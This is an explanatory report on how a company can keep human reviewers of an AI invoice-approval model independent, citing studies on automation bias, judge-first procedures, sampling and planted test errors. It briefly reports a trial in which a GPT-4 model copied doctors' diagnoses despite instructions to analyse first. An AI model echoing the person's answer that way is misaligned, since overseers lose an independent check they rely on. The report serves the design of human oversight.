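People don't always absorb a model's mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that people had done so on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts of an event into one community forecast.

Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an outcome nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

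The main test used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each one, Spiro compared the last community forecast before 1 November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but people and models might both have been closer to the truth. To separate these explanations, Spiro fitted the equation

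change in forecast = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (models' forecast − earlier forecast).

Here c measures how far the community moved towards the models, beyond any movement towards the actual outcome. The estimate was 0.023, with a 95% range from −0.027 to 0.073, so the community moved about 2% of the way towards the models, though the true figure could be zero.

This is evidence against a large early effect on Metaculus, but much weaker evidence against a small one, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The later forecasts also came so soon after ChatGPT's launch that few forecasters may have been using it, and nobody could yet have consulted the three models in the comparison. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than those models, so they had little reason to copy them, and much less than a clerk has when checking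 a model that is nearly always right.

Another of Spiro's results suggests that people can share models' errors without having seen their answers. Across five topics, the community's errors before ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. Five topics are too few to be conclusive, but a clerk who has never seen the model's answer might still miss some of the same forgeries. The company should therefore give its clerks some of the 1,000 bad invoices from its earlier test and count how many both they and the approver miss.

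### Judging before seeing the model's answer

The company can protect a reviewer's independence with this procedure:

1. The reviewer sees the invoice, the order, the delivery record and the bank's confirmation, but no score, summary or verdict from the model.
2. The reviewer records "pay", "hold" or "unsure", a confidence rating and the main reason.
3. The software locks that record and then shows the model's answer.
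4. The reviewer can add a second verdict but cannot change the first. If the first verdict differs from the model's, the payment waits for another person to decide.

Hatmi's simulation favoured recording a judgment first, and *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) shows why the software should lock that judgment. In the experiment, 150 people judged the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases, with advice from a fictitious AI that was wrong about the last case. On that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the advice were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

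Most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the advice and could confirm or modify their answers. Only 43.2% of them were then right, compared with 34.2% of the group that saw the advice first. That difference could be due to chance. A second experiment with 260 people had a similar result. Agudo and colleagues conclude that a third party should settle disagreements between the person and the AI.

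These figures might overstate the harm to a payment check. In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong verdict, while 67 chose "medium probability of guilt", which counted as wrong. A clerk who became similarly unsure about a forged invoice would still stop the payment.

The person checking a decision should read the documents before any AI summary of them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people product reviews and AI summaries of reviews in different orders. Whichever came first anchored people's opinions, and only the reviews could shift an opinion already formed. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them, so asking the person checking whether a summary influenced them is a poor test.

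The form needs an "unsure" option that clerks feel free to use, because *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people admit ignorance less readily when they have AI advice, even if it is wrong. Confidence ratings are also useful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. That analysis covered only 27 people, but it suggests that hesitant first verdicts most need protection from the AI's influence.

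Giving the reviewer a narrower question may also help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that seeing a model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, with no significant gain on those it got wrong. People who worked on parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show this gap. A clerk could answer "Who owns this account?" without learning what the model decided.

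### What the order costs

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 70 US doctors and a customised GPT-4. Doctors scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they judged first, but the difference was not statistically significant. They scored 75% with ordinary reference sources alone.

Judging first took 688 seconds a case instead of 631. The 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

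Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This is an argument against judging first when the aim is the best average decision, because the AI alone did at least as well as the doctors and following it usually helped. But the company wants its reviewers to catch the cases the model gets wrong.

The trial also showed that the model can copy the person, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. The company should therefore run the model before the review, or at least keep the clerk's verdict out of its prompt.

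### Choosing which invoices people see

Suppose an independent review takes six minutes and staff time costs €45 an hour. Each review then costs €4.50, and reviewing all 120,000 invoices a year would cost €540,000. Faults cost an average of €120,000 a year, so people can only review a sample.

The company should send clerks an unlabelled mix of approved, held and randomly chosen invoices. If clerks receive only the invoices the model scored as doubtful, they may never see a forgery that it scored highly. A queue of only approved invoices would also reveal the model's decision before the clerks start checking.

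A small random sample can find a large fault quickly. Suppose clerks review 20 random invoices a day during the fault that makes 5% of payments wrong, and the company investigates after they catch three. Clerks who judge independently might catch 80% of the bad invoices they see, while clerks who mostly follow the model might catch 20%:

| | Judge independently | Mostly follow the model |
|---|---|---|
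| Bad invoices caught per day | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average days to catch three | just under 4 | 15 |
| Loss by then | €75,000 | €300,000 |
| Average yearly saving, at one fault in five years | €105,000 | €60,000 |

The reviews cost €32,400 a year in either case. The savings depend on the company otherwise taking 30 days to notice the fault. If daily reconciliation already finds it in five days, independent reviews save only about €5,000 a year on that kind of fault. They would then be worth the cost only if they also caught enough errors that reconciliation misses, such as genuine invoices paid into a fraudster's account.

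Random samples are poor at catching rare errors. If one invoice in 1,000 is bad, 7,200 random reviews a year will include only about seven bad ones. Clerks should therefore also review the riskiest invoices, such as large ones and those on which two checks disagree. The company should record these results separately, because the error rate among risky invoices is a poor estimate of the rate among the rest.

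The reliability of a clean sample also depends on how well the reviewers catch errors. If clerks find no errors in 300 random invoices, the true error rate is probably below 1%, provided they would have caught every error. If they catch only 80% of errors, that limit rises to about 1.25%.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The company can plant errors to measure how many the clerks catch. It might add 12 false invoices each month to the 600 or so that clerks review. Each would carry a marker, hidden from the clerks, that makes the payment program block it. If clerks stopped 58 of the 72 planted over six months, their catch rate would be about 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 70% to 90%.

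Clerks should give a verdict on each planted invoice, then see a false approval from the model and decide again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes how researchers measure deference by comparing people's answers before and after advice. If clerks held 58 of the 72 at first but only 40 after seeing the approvals, deference would account for the 18 they released. The company should also count the genuine invoices clerks hold, since a clerk who held everything would catch every planted error.

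Planted errors can also help set the workload. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit cut people's accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. But a clerk who works faster may still find more errors in total. In a random sample, someone who catches 60% of errors at 80 invoices a day would find more than someone who catches 80% at 40 a day. The faster pace may be better for detecting a widespread fault, while the slower one suits large invoices, where a single miss is expensive.

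Clerks should know that the company plants errors, and they should learn soon after each one whether they caught it. Quick feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers, and the planted errors give clerks some practice at finding mistakes they would otherwise rarely see.

### Loss of skill

Practice matters because people who rely on a model may become worse at working without it. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues as evidence that doctors' unaided performance can decline when they rely on AI. A heavier workload or a change in patients can also cause a decline, so attributing all of it to AI requires a comparison group.

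The company can watch for the same problem by tracking the clerks' first verdicts on planted invoices of similar difficulty. A falling catch rate might mean that the clerks are losing skill, are tired or have too many invoices. Comparing them with clerks who still process invoices by hand would help to identify the cause. New staff who start by reviewing a model's decisions may never learn to make those decisions themselves, so they should first spend time approving invoices unaided.

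### Where a rule or a classifier is the better check

People are most useful when someone has to obtain new evidence or interpret an unusual case. They are a poor choice for exact comparisons that recur hundreds of times a day. A rule can compare 333 account numbers without the errors that fatigue causes, and its result doesn't depend on what the model decided. A classifier is better when the warning signs are spread over many recorded facts and the company has enough labelled outcomes to train one.

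| Question | Better check |
|---|---|
| Does the amount match the order? | Rule |
| Did the bank details change in the last 30 days? | Rule |
| Is this mix of amount, supplier and timing unusual? | Classifier |
| Does the supplier confirm the new account? | Person |
| Does the explanation for an odd invoice make sense? | Person |

Emails need human judgment more often than invoices do, but a review costs €4.50 and an error costs €5, so checking replies before they go out would cost more than it saved unless at least nine in ten were wrong. Clerks could instead read a few dozen replies a week to look for a shared fault.

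The sample check is the best place to use people. If clerks judged each sampled case before seeing the model's answer, the check would no longer rely on the shared model, though the clerks would still need the original order and the bank's confirmation.
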